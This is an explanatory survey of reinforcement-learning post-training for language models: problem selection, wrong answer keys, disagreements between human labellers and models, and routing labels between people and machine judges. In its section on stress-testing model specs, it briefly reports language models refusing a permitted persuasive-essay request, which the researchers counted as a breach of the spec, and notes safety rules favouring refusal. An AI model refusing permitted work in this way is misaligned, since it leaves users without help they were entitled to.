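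The result of picking the hardest tenth also depends on the problem set. In Koyluoglu's set, the hardest tenth would contain only problems that the model failed on all eight attempts.

### Wrong answer keys

A rule that favours hard problems may keep choosing one whose answer key is wrong. Suppose a problem asks how much of a drug to give a 20 kg child at 15 mg per kilogram. The right dose is 300 mg, but the key has a misplaced decimal point and gives 30 mg. If the policy always answers 300 mg, the grading program marks every attempt wrong, and the problem looks impossibly hard however good the policy becomes.

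The wrong label does more harm if the policy answers 30 in one of eight attempts. That answer gets an advantage of 2.47, and the seven correct ones get −0.35 each. Training then makes the wrong answer more common, which moves the measured success rate towards 50% and raises the problem's priority. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls label errors that training reinforces active noise, and those that only waste effort inactive noise.

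Selecting problems can increase the share that have wrong answer keys. If 300 of 10,000 problems have wrong keys, a model practising on randomly chosen problems will meet one 3% of the time. If a filter keeps only the 1,800 problems on which the model gets mixed results, and these include all 300 with wrong keys, the rate rises to 17%.

Studies disagree about how much harm wrong answer keys do. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most common mistake, which should produce active noise. With up to 30% of keys wrong, test scores mostly stayed close to those from clean keys. Qwen models' scores on maths and science held up with as many as 70% wrong, but scores fell at 50% for Llama models and on graph problems. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found a measurable loss at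 20–30% and no safe level. With half the annotations wrong, models trained with improved algorithms still scored 3.1 to 7.3% below those trained with plain GRPO on clean data. The studies may partly disagree over what counts as a small loss, but tolerance also varies by model and subject.

One remedy for wrong answer keys is to check the keys of problems that stay hard while similar ones become easy. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* automatically replaces a suspect key with the policy's majority answer, if that answer has been growing more common and has stayed the same over time. Like other training on a model's own majority vote, this can reinforce the model's mistakes.

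Even with a correct answer key, a grading program can also mark a right answer wrong if it doesn't recognise an equivalent form. Yu and colleagues had a language model rewrite problems so that every answer was a whole number. One problem's answer was 11 − 2√6, so the rewritten version asked for 11 + 2 + 6 = 19.

### Problems that selection leaves behind

A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail eight attempts in a row 66% of the time, so a filter applied only once, after eight attempts, will discard many problems the policy could learn from. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), SRPO drops problems whose sampled answers are all right but keeps those whose answers are all wrong, since the policy may solve them later in training. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) gives extra weight to the rare right answers on hard problems and reports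 higher accuracy than GRPO and DAPO.

Koyluoglu's method almost never chose problems the untrained model had failed every time. It improved reliability: the model newly solved about 21 of the 500 test problems on all 16 attempts, compared with 16 for random choice. The share of problems solved at least once was no higher than with random choice. Hints or partial solutions might help the model solve the hardest problems, but he didn't test them.

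Selection can also narrow what the policy practises. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) points out that the most useful training problems may not resemble those the policy will face. If questions about paediatric doses have middling success rates, they may displace questions about adult doses, which most users ask about. Setting a minimum share for each topic would prevent this, and importance weights can partly correct it.

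A policy can forget how to solve problems it has mastered, so they still need attention. *ReNCE* (2026) permanently removes a problem once the policy solves it in more than 80% of attempts. This saves computation, but training will not detect any later decline on that problem. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) instead schedules reviews of mastered problems and uses the results to detect and repair losses. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), adding replay to GRPO led to higher final training rewards in all six maths and coding settings shown. Replay also better preserved the range of problems the policy could solve at least once in many attempts.

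### A success rate of 50% can be well known

A success rate near 50% is easy to confuse with epistemic uncertainty. If the policy solves a problem in 500 of 1,000 attempts, its success rate is known to within about three percentage points. One success in two attempts gives the same 50% estimate, but the true rate could be almost anything. The p(1 − p) score is 0.25 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

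Some selectors track a problem's estimated success rate separately from the uncertainty in that estimate. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (2026) keeps a bell curve for each problem's success rate p, on a transformed scale, and scores the problem by averaging p(1 − p) over the curve. If the policy hasn't tried an easy problem for a long time, the curve widens to include middling rates, and the problem's score rises until the selector picks it again. More attempts reduce the uncertainty about the rate, but only training can change the rate itself.

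Training can't always change a model's success rate on a question. Foster and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether a just-flipped coin landed on heads or tails. The model will be right half the time however long it trains, so the question keeps the highest possible selection score, just as random rewards kept the prediction error high in prioritised replay. *Beyond Solvability* (2026) therefore favours tasks whose rewards respond to continued training.

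Measuring that response for a single problem takes many attempts. Detecting a rise in success rate from 50% to 60% with reasonable confidence requires about 200 attempts before training and 200 after, but a typical group has eight or 16. Methods that select problems by progress therefore have to pool similar problems, and they can miss a few coin-flip questions in a pool that is improving overall.

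## What a disagreement between a person and a model shows

A pharmacist compares the two ibuprofen answers and picks A, the warning, but the reward model gives B, the cheerful answer, a higher score. This is a human-AI disagreement, a case where a person's judgement differs from a model's. Committee disagreement is among models, and annotator disagreement is among people. A human-AI disagreement can occur without either, as when every model in a committee scores B higher and every pharmacist picks A.

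Developers can calculate committee disagreement before they buy any labels, but they discover a human-AI disagreement only after a person has judged the case. A human-AI disagreement therefore mainly helps them decide what to do next, such as getting a second opinion or looking for similar cases.

A disagreement deserves more attention when the model is confident. If the model gives one poem a 52% chance of winning, people should pick the other 48% of the time even if that estimate is perfect, so a disagreement is unremarkable. If a calibrated model gives answer B a 98% chance of winning, people should pick A only 2% of the time.

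### Five possible causes

- The model is wrong. It has learnt from questions about mild headaches that reassuring answers usually win, so it scores B higher.
- The person is wrong or hurried. A crowd worker at the end of a shift picks B after reading the first line of each answer.
- The instructions are unclear. They ask for "the more helpful answer" without saying whether advice to see a pharmacist counts as help or as padding.
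- Reasonable people differ. Two answers give the same correct warning, one in two sentences and one in two paragraphs, and this person likes the short one.
- One side has information the other lacks. The user mentioned kidney disease earlier in the conversation. The model's input includes that message, but the labeller's screen shows only the last question.

The missing information can also be about the model itself. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better only if the car will drive it without mistakes. In a study, they changed human labellers' preferences by changing what the labellers believed about the agent's abilities. The assistant's labellers face a similar choice if one answer offers to check whether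 the user's tablets interact and the other sends the user to a pharmacist. Their preference will depend on how well they think the assistant can do this check.

Training on the human label is the right response to a disagreement only if the model is wrong. A tired worker's label needs a second opinion, and unclear instructions need rewriting. If tastes differ, developers can record both views, and if one side lacks information, developers can supply the missing information.

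### Who is right when they disagree

Suppose every case has two possible labels, one of them right, and the person's errors are independent of the model's. If the person is right with probability h and the model with probability m, then

disagreement rate = h(1 − m) + (1 − h)m

and the person is right in a share h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)m] of the disagreements. The table applies this to 1,000 cases labelled by a person who is right 90% of the time.

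| | Model right 75% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person is right | 225 | 45 |
| Only the model is right | 75 | 95 |
| Total disagreements | 300 | 140 |
| Person's share of right answers in disagreements | 75% | 32% |
| Both are wrong | 25 | 5 |

The person is equally careful in both columns. The better model leaves fewer mistakes for the person to catch, so most of the remaining disagreements come from the person's mistakes. When the person and the model are equally accurate, each is right in half of the disagreements, and once the model is more accurate, it is right in most of them.

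Developers often treat the human label as the correction. With the weaker model, this fixes 225 labels and spoils 75, so accuracy rises from 75% to 90%. With the stronger model, it fixes 45 and spoils 95, so accuracy falls from 95% to 90%. The 140 disagreements are still a good place to look for the stronger model's errors, because they contain 45 of its 50 mistakes, while a random sample of the same size would contain about seven.

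Whose label to trust depends on how accurate the person and the model each are on the kind of case in dispute. A model might be right 95% of the time about dosage arithmetic but 75% of the time about whether an answer sounds kind, so a single rule for choosing between their labels could be right for one kind of case and wrong for the other.

### When people and models find the same cases hard

A person's errors and a model's are unlikely to be independent. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. They labelled 100 texts per study themselves and had 13 language models label the same texts under the same instructions. They then set one person's label aside and checked whether the other two people agreed. In the seven studies with more reliable human labels, the models matched the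 label set aside on about 89% of the texts where the other two people agreed, but only 66% of those where they differed. Two randomly drawn models gave different labels 7.5% of the time on texts where all three people agreed, and 25% of the time on texts that divided them.

When a person and a model find the same cases hard, the more accurate side is right in a larger share of their disagreements. Suppose the person is right on 90% of 1,000 cases and the model on 95%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 5 cases, and the person would be right in 32% of the disagreements. If both are instead wrong on 25 cases, only the person is wrong on 75 and only the model on 25, so the person is right in 25% of the 100 disagreements. Half of the model's 50 errors also produce no disagreement, because the person gets the same cases wrong.

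Both calculations assume that every case has a right answer. Nakamura and colleagues think that many disputed texts have no right answer, or that the instructions fail to settle them. For one study, they rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several recent models reached similar levels of agreement with the people, although two small models did worse with the longer instructions. The three people had no training or practice round, so a trained team would probably have agreed more from the start.

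### What adjudicators decide

Adjudication gives a disputed case to a third party, who ideally doesn't know which label came from the person and which from the model. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues did this in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) for four datasets that record whether a text is consistent with its source. They combined the predictions of four language models. Whenever the combined prediction differed from the original label, two of the researchers rejudged the case without seeing either label.

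| Dataset | Cases in dispute | Original label wrong | Share of disputes the model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| Fact checking | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The models were right more often when they were more confident. Above 95% confidence, they were right in over two-thirds of disagreements. The models included GPT-4 and two much smaller ones, so a current model would probably be right more often.

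Adjudicators sided with newer models more often in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), which checked summaries for unsupported claims. When GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both disagreed with the original label, the adjudicators agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one dataset and 55 of 63 from another. But the adjudicators could read the models' reasons and had none from the original annotators, which may have led them to side with the models in some cases. If the adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote settled the label, and each of the two models had a vote.

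*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) set stricter conditions for human relabelling when it compared two machine judges. The annotator could use reference books and calculators, but could not consult language-model assistants or the original labels. Replacing the original labels with the new ones shifted the comparison toward GPT-6 by 1.7 percentage points on one task and 3.3 on another.

If adjudicators see only disputed cases, they can't correct mistakes that the person and the model share. In the example with 25 shared mistakes, a model that is right 95% of the time would appear to be right 97.5% of the time, even if every adjudication were correct. Checking a random sample of undisputed cases would reveal the difference.

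### The argument for prioritising disagreements

The argument for giving disagreements priority has five premises, each open to an objection.

1. If a person and a model disagree, one of them is wrong. This is true of a drug dose, but not of two accurate answers that differ only in length.
2. The model is usually the one that is wrong. This stops being true once the model is more accurate than the labeller on that kind of case.
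3. A label that contradicts the model teaches it more than one that confirms it. It does push the scores harder, but it does so even when it is a mistake.
4. Disagreements contain more of the model's errors than random cases do. In the example with independent errors, the stronger model is wrong in 32% of disagreements and 5% of all cases. But finding those 140 disagreements takes 1,000 human labels, and shared mistakes never appear among them.
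5. Correcting the errors will improve the policy. If many disputed cases are ambiguous, however, extra training on them may only teach the policy one labeller's taste.

These objections weaken some uses of disagreement more than others. Disputed cases are worth reviewing even when the model is more accurate than the person, because they contain so many of the model's errors. Giving the human labels extra weight in training is justified only if the model is usually wrong in those cases.

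Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement among models to choose which texts people review, after a first random sample. This finds many texts that would also divide people, but it misses any error that all the models make. Some systems use a similar method to decide whether a person or a machine judges each case.

### Why people disagree with one another

If people often disagree among themselves, a single person's disagreement with a model is weak evidence that the model is wrong. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two preference datasets in which several people labeled each pair of answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out cases where people had only slight preferences. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and classified the causes.

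| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical detail | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |

Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%. Mistakes in an answer lead to disagreement when some annotators miss them or consider them minor. Classifying the causes also takes judgement, and the researchers agreed only moderately when they classified the same pairs separately.

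Annotators also have to decide which of several good aims matters most. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair better followed each of 21 principles. The principles conflicted on 15–20% of pairs, so the annotator had to choose between them. For the ibuprofen question, for example, one principle might favour reducing the user's anxiety and another referring them to an expert.

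When all the principles that favoured either answer favoured the same one, annotators still chose the other in 28.9% of cases in one dataset and 14.4% in another. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but the annotators may have been following other principles, since neither dataset came with a complete list. GPT-4o, which decided which answer each principle favoured, may also have misjudged some pairs. When the researchers tested GPT-4o as an annotator, it went against the principles less than 1% of the time, but it was being checked against its own judgments of what they favoured.

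### Noise to remove or information to keep

One response is to treat disagreement as noise around a true preference. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate how reliable each annotator is and which answer is really better, alternating between the two estimates until they settle. Their method then gives each pair a training weight of

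½ × (1 + tanh(s/λ)), where s = 1 − entropy of the reliability-weighted vote

The entropy is in bits, so s is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split, and λ sets how sharply the weight rises with agreement. If five equally reliable annotators split three to two, s is only 0.03. The weight is never below one half, so an evenly split pair keeps at least half the influence of a unanimous one. Huang and colleagues report better results than standard training methods that ignore annotators' reliability.

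The method handles workers who click at random well, but it is less suitable when a minority of annotators have different tastes. If most annotators like long answers, the method will treat someone who consistently prefers short ones as unreliable and discount their labels.

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) take the opposite position in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, arguing that variation in human labels reflects real differences in values and should be preserved as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*). They still want to remove plain errors, such as misread instructions, but acknowledge that these are hard to tell from legitimate variation in practice. They recommend publishing every annotator's label instead of a majority vote. If a system must give one answer, they suggest following courts, which issue one binding ruling but record dissenting opinions.

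Both positions can be right about different tasks. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) divides tasks by how much they depend on the annotator. Counting the times an answer mentions kidneys has one correct result, so disagreement is noise. What counts as a clear warning can be defined fairly well, though some borderline cases will remain. Whether an answer sounds caring depends on the annotator's own experience, so disagreement about it is information worth keeping. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, a model has a pattern to learn when the disagreement is systematic, but not when it is random.

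Ordinary preference labels often can't show which kind of disagreement the developers have. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this for anonymous labels that force a choice between two answers. An even split between answers could arise in any of these ways:

| What people are like | Two different people disagree | One person asked twice disagrees | Would say "neither" if allowed |
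|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks a side, but inconsistently | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer each answer | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Anonymous forced choices reveal only the even split, which is the same in every row. Asking the same people twice identifies lasting disagreement, measured by

τ = 2 × (disagreement rate between people − disagreement rate of people with themselves)

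which is 1 for the firm split and 0 in the other two rows. Allowing people to answer "neither" separates those two. Developers can then average out the inconsistency, tailor answers to different groups, or ask what would settle the matter, depending on which row they are in.

Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting these extra labels for a smaller calibration set. They tested the method only on simulated people, whose second answer is independent of the first. Real people may remember their first answer and appear more consistent than they are.

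### Labels that record a spread of views

A label can record that three people chose A and two chose B, but many reward models lose this information. In *Diverging Preferences*, a reward model trained on combined ratings from HelpSteer2 scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart on a five-point scale when annotators agreed. When annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, the gap was still 1.34. Training would therefore push the policy towards one answer nearly as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

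The researchers instead trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer, using every annotator's label. This made the models 16 percentage points more likely to rank a random pair of answers that annotators disagreed on as more divisive than a random pair they agreed on.

A final statistic can also reflect a spread. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are clearly safe, 30 are clearly unsafe and 20 are ambiguous. Nakamura and colleagues would report that between 50% and 70% are safe, without labeling the ambiguous ones safe or unsafe. The range becomes too wide to be useful if most cases are ambiguous.

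### Using disagreement to test written rules

AI companies write rules for how their models should behave, and both human labellers and machine judges may have to apply those rules. Disagreements over how to apply a rule can show that its wording is unclear.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 410,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following a user's instructions and giving honest business advice. Twelve models answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores and counted 1.5 or more as high, as when half the models' answers score 5 and half score 2.

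The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. Three machine judges decided by majority vote whether each answer complied. All five models' answers failed the check or were ambiguous in 0.7% of low-disagreement cases and 9.7% of high-disagreement ones. If five quite different answers all fail, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. They found cases where the rule to assume good intentions favoured answering a question while a safety rule favoured refusing it.

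The judges also disagreed with one another. Each pair agreed on 68–77% of answers. One dispute was over an answer explaining how banks assess loans. One judge accepted it as educational, while another said it broke the rule on regulated advice because it had no disclaimer. A clearer rule about disclaimers would settle this dispute.

Disagreement does not always point to an unclear rule. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tests whether models can tell what an automated checker is able to verify. Models gave confident but opposite answers, and the same model sometimes reversed its answer when the question was reworded. The paper argues that real ambiguity should make models uncertain, so the fault may lie with the models, but someone still has to read the rule to check. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) compares different ways of applying one fixed set of principles,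 such as a majority vote among them or a strict order of priority. When the results differ, it treats the difference as a measure of how much the written principles leave open, without assuming that either method is wrong.

Agreement between models can also be misleading. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, so a search for disagreements among them would have missed this case. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues considered the refusals a breach of the Model Spec's rule on presenting any point of view.

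A model can search a specification for contradictions directly. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026), an automated check of 405 rules from the Model Spec found 13 possible inconsistencies, and people confirmed five of them. The other eight were false alarms, which is acceptable for a check that cost $55.62 in total.

*Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) compared the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, with public opinion. About 1,000 people ranked four answers to each of several requests, and a model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

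OpenAI sorted the proposals into clarifications, where people wanted what the rules already intended, and changes of principle, where they wanted something different. It adopted some and set others aside. The 80% figure depends partly on the ranking model, which had been trained on human preference data and may have relied on that training when a rule was vague. OpenAI also didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched their views.

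### Rewriting the instruction

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, use disagreements to amend the rules for content moderation.

1. Models from several companies label the same conversations using the same written definition.
2. When they disagree, an AI tool traces the dispute to a section of the definition and drafts a change.
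3. A person accepts, edits or rejects the change.
4. The models label the conversations again to check that the change settled the dispute without causing new ones.

With paragraph-long definitions, pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 conversations per 1,000. The detailed definitions, one of them over 300 lines long, reduced this to below 3 per 1,000 for the most capable models. The largest reduction was 57-fold.

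People found the long definitions harder to apply. For non-violent crime, three people disagreed on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, while three models reading the same document disagreed on 84. Some annotators filed a conversation under a related category instead of checking whether it also met this definition. Others reacted to alarming words without applying the definition. In disputes like these, the human label can be wrong even though the annotator was paying attention.

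More detailed rules can also lead labellers to agree on the wrong labels. Kraus and Kroll recount a study that defined television violence so strictly that *America's Funniest Home Videos* fell into the same category as a crime drama. The labels were consistent, but few viewers would have accepted them. A rule that every medical answer must include a warning would have the same weakness if it forced labellers to prefer an answer with a useless warning to one with a good explanation.

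If people still disagree over values after everyone understands the question, rewriting the rule can't settle the dispute. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes marking such rules as contested and recording one or more minority versions beside the main one. A rule would count as contested only if the disagreement persists after informed discussion and follows differences in people's social position. For the assistant, a rule about stating drug interactions correctly could be settled, while one about how far to defer to a patient's family might be contested. Regular reviews would return a rule to settled status if the disagreement disappeared. Until then, developers would decide how the model should act on the rule in each setting where they train or deploy the model.

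## Dividing the labelling between people and machine judges

Human labels for 100,000 preference pairs would cost $100,000 at a dollar each. If a machine judge labelled every pair for under a cent each and people relabelled only the 6% it was most likely to have got wrong, the total would be under $7,000. The difficulty is identifying that 6% without having people label the other pairs too.

### Correcting a machine's labels

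In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) look for a machine's mistakes by checking its labels against one another. Their method, reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, works in rounds.

1. A general-purpose language model such as GPT-4o labels every pair, following a short description of the task and of what makes a good answer.
2. The developers fit a reward model to those labels.
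3. For each pair, they subtract the reward model's score for the rejected answer from its score for the chosen one. The gap is negative if the reward model prefers the answer that the language model rejected.
4. A program ranks the pairs from the largest gap to the smallest, plots the gaps as a curve, and finds two bends in it: the "elbow" near the top and the "knee" near the bottom.
5. The labels at the very bottom are probably wrong, so the program flips them without asking anyone. People start labelling at the "reflection point", where the gap is as far below zero as the elbow is above it. If the elbow is at +3, they start at −3.
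6. The developers fit a new reward model to the human labels and the more trustworthy machine labels, and the next round begins.

This works because a reward model learns the patterns that most of the labels share. If GPT-4o usually picks the safer medical answer but chose the wrong one in the ibuprofen pair, the reward model will still prefer the warning, and the pair will fall at the bottom of the curve. A consistent bias is harder to catch. If GPT-4o always favours longer answers, the reward model will learn to do the same, and the wrong labels will be near the top. The only safeguard against this is having people check a small sample, under 0.1% of the data.

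Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, measuring how often the reward model picked the preferred answer in new pairs. On HH-RLHF, a set of chatbot answers compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, accuracy rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the pairs. On summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7%. The gain per human label on HH-RLHF was 15.9 times the gain from labelling randomly chosen pairs, so the random labels added only about one point.

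The choice of pairs doesn't explain all of that advantage. The full method also repeats each human label four times in the training data and leaves out machine labels near the knee, where many are wrong. The next table shows accuracy after five rounds with parts of the method removed, starting from labels by the weaker GPT-4o mini.

| Version | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 75.0% | 74.7% |
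| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, but no repetition or filtering | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Without repetition and filtering, the well-chosen human labels made almost no difference, because the machine's labels far outnumbered them. The random baseline added human labels to the machine's without either step, so it doesn't show how well random pairs would do with both.

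### Human labels that a reward model had corrected

Some of the "human" labels in these experiments differed from the ones people had given. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then flipped every label that differed from the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in the Reddit data. They treated the resulting labels as the truth in every experiment.

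They did this because an annotator's mistake looks much like a hard case on the curve. Otherwise, the method would select the pairs with the worst human labels and carry those errors into later rounds. They also have some evidence that flipping improved the data. A policy trained by DPO on the flipped HH-RLHF labels beat its starting model 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for one trained on the original labels. For the summaries, the figures were 60.2% and 59.4%.

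Even if flipping removed more errors than it added, it made the test easier. The ground-truth labels now agreed with a reward model on every training pair, so another reward model could learn them more easily than ordinary human choices. In real use, people would make their usual mistakes when labelling the hardest pairs, and the method would repeat each mistake four times. The results show that a few targeted labels can recover a consistent standard, but they don't show whether 6% of ordinary human labels would do as well.

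The same caveat applies to the finding that the method can beat full human labelling. On HH-RLHF, the method's policy won 58.1% of comparisons with the starting model, against 55.7% for the policy trained with "human" labels on every pair, but those "human" labels were also the flipped ones.

### Letting the model label what it is sure of

RLTHF begins with labels from an outside language model, whereas *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) uses the policy itself as the machine judge. If the policy's DPO scores for the two answers differ by less than a threshold, the method requests a human label. Otherwise it uses the policy's own preference as the label. With a threshold of 1.5, the policy labels a pair when its scores imply at least an 82% probability that one answer is better.

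The experiments used an existing dataset of about 62,000 labelled pairs and six standard tests, including TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school maths).

| Method | Labels bought | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 62,000 | 41.9 | 29.7 | 58.7 |
| Threshold 1.0 | 16,000 | 48.4 | 20.4 | 58.1 |
| Threshold 1.3 | 24,000 | 47.6 | 24.4 | 58.6 |
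| Threshold 1.5 | 32,000 | 45.5 | 28.5 | 59.0 |
| Threshold 1.8 | 43,000 | 43.2 | 29.3 | 58.8 |
| Threshold 1.2, discarding confident pairs | 43,000 | 41.8 | 28.8 | 58.5 |

The abstract fairly describes the method as matching ordinary DPO. With a threshold of 1.5 and about half the labels, it scored slightly higher overall, but the whole lead came from TruthfulQA, and its average on the other five tests was 0.3 points lower.

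Increasing the share of model-written labels raised the policy's TruthfulQA score by up to 6.5 points and lowered its maths score by up to 9.3. An average over six tests largely hides this trade-off. Training on a model's own labels can also reinforce its mistakes.

Ji and colleagues prove that a simpler version of the method requires about d²/Δ² labels however long training runs, where d is the number of features and Δ is the smallest lead of the best answer over any worse one. That version selects unfamiliar pairs for labelling and doesn't train on the others. The version for language models selects pairs with close scores and also trains on labels it generates itself, so the proof doesn't cover it.

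### An automatic threshold

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, replace the fixed threshold with one that adapts to each batch of questions. The policy generates 20 answers to every question, and each reward model in a committee votes for the answer it scores highest.

1. The vote entropy, which measures how widely the votes are spread, gives each question a disagreement score.
2. A program sorts the scores and tries every way of cutting the list in two. It keeps the cut with the largest value of w₀w₁(u₀ − u₁)², where w₀ and w₁ are the shares of questions in the two groups and u₀ and u₁ are the groups' average scores. This is Otsu's method, which comes from image processing.
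3. An ambiguity filter removes pairs of answers for which the members' average entropy exceeds 0.6 nats. If the members agree, this covers any prediction between 29% and 71%.
4. For questions above the cut, the oracle labels a pair. One answer is the favourite of a randomly drawn member, and the other is the one whose score gap to it varies most across the committee.
5. For questions below the cut, the committee labels the pair it is most confident about.

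The policy trains on labels from both the oracle and the committee, but the committee trains only on the oracle's labels, because learning from its own would gradually corrupt its estimates.

The filter is meant to keep near-ties out of training, but removing it made only a small difference.

Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with online DPO, which uses an oracle's label for every question, and with SEA, an earlier method that also mixes labels from an oracle and a committee. The percentages below are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length, with a separate machine judge comparing the answers.

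| Policy | AERO | SEA | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 15.3% (31,500 labels) | 14.2% (45,300) | 12.9% (64,000) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.7% (27,300) | 11.5% (45,300) | 8.8% (64,000) |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.4% (18,300) | 44.4% (27,300) | 40.5% (38,400) |

AERO used 30–40% fewer labels than SEA. Its win rate was clearly higher only on Qwen, and the largest model had only one run. The best evidence for the routing itself comes from comparing AERO, on the smaller Llama model, with a control that sent the same share of questions to the oracle but picked them at random. AERO had a higher average win rate than the control at every label budget they shared, and it did better overall in all three pairs of runs.

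A drawback of the automatic threshold is that Otsu's method depends only on how the scores in a batch compare with one another. If every score fell to a tenth of its value, the method would split the batch in the same place and the oracle would get just as many questions. On Qwen, AERO used 53% as many labels as online DPO in the first 100 rounds and 47% as many in the last 200, so its use of labels hardly fell as the committee learnt.

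The oracle was a fixed reward model, so it always gave the same answer to the same pair. Singhal and colleagues say that tests with noisy or real human feedback are still needed. People may be least consistent on high-disagreement questions, which would reduce the saving.

### Calling a stronger judge

The better judge can be another model. Xu, Lu and colleagues send a pair to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 when their reward model's epistemic uncertainty passes a threshold. They don't route on aleatoric uncertainty, which a better judge can't reduce. R1 writes out its reasoning before judging, which makes it more accurate than the reward model but much slower.

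The table shows accuracy on two tests of reward models when R1 judges the most uncertain pairs or the same number of random ones.

| Share of pairs sent to R1 | RewardBench, uncertain | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, uncertain | RM-Bench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| About 10% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| About 25% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
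| About 43% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending 43% of the pairs captured 86% of the possible gain. On RM-Bench, which is harder because its answers have misleading styles, sending a similar share captured only 69%. Many of the remaining errors were on pairs that the reward model had not marked as uncertain.

Counting calls understates the time needed, because R1 takes longer on uncertain pairs. On RewardBench, a quarter of the pairs took 540 seconds when chosen by uncertainty and 361 seconds when chosen at random. Routing by uncertainty still used time better, since it reached 89.2% in 245 seconds.

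The benefit was less clear when Xu, Lu and colleagues trained policies this way. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, the win rate was 28.1% without R1, 29.8% when R1 judged the most uncertain 18% of comparisons, and 28.5% when it judged a similar number chosen at random. Differences of a point or two may be noise, because the win rate fell to 26.5% when R1 judged a smaller random set, even though R1 is the better judge.

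The reward model in this system never trains on R1's verdicts, so it stays uncertain about the same kinds of pairs, and the developers keep paying for R1's verdicts on them. Xu, Lu and colleagues suggest adding the verdicts to the reward model's training data and sending the most uncertain pairs to people.

*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a labelling system for online retail in which a language model answers directly where that is reliable, reasons first where reasoning is likely to help, and leaves the remaining cases to people. The paper treats the human reviewers' answers as correct, but acknowledges that people can be inconsistent, especially on subjective rules.

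### Predicting where a person helps

*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes HyPER, a system that estimates how much a human label would improve the finished reward model. HyPER needs a dataset in which every pair has both a human and a machine label, so the researchers collected over 10,000 pairs labelled by both people and GPT-4. Miranda (2024) explains the steps in a blog post.

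1. The researchers build many mixtures of the data, using the human label for some pairs and GPT-4's for the rest.
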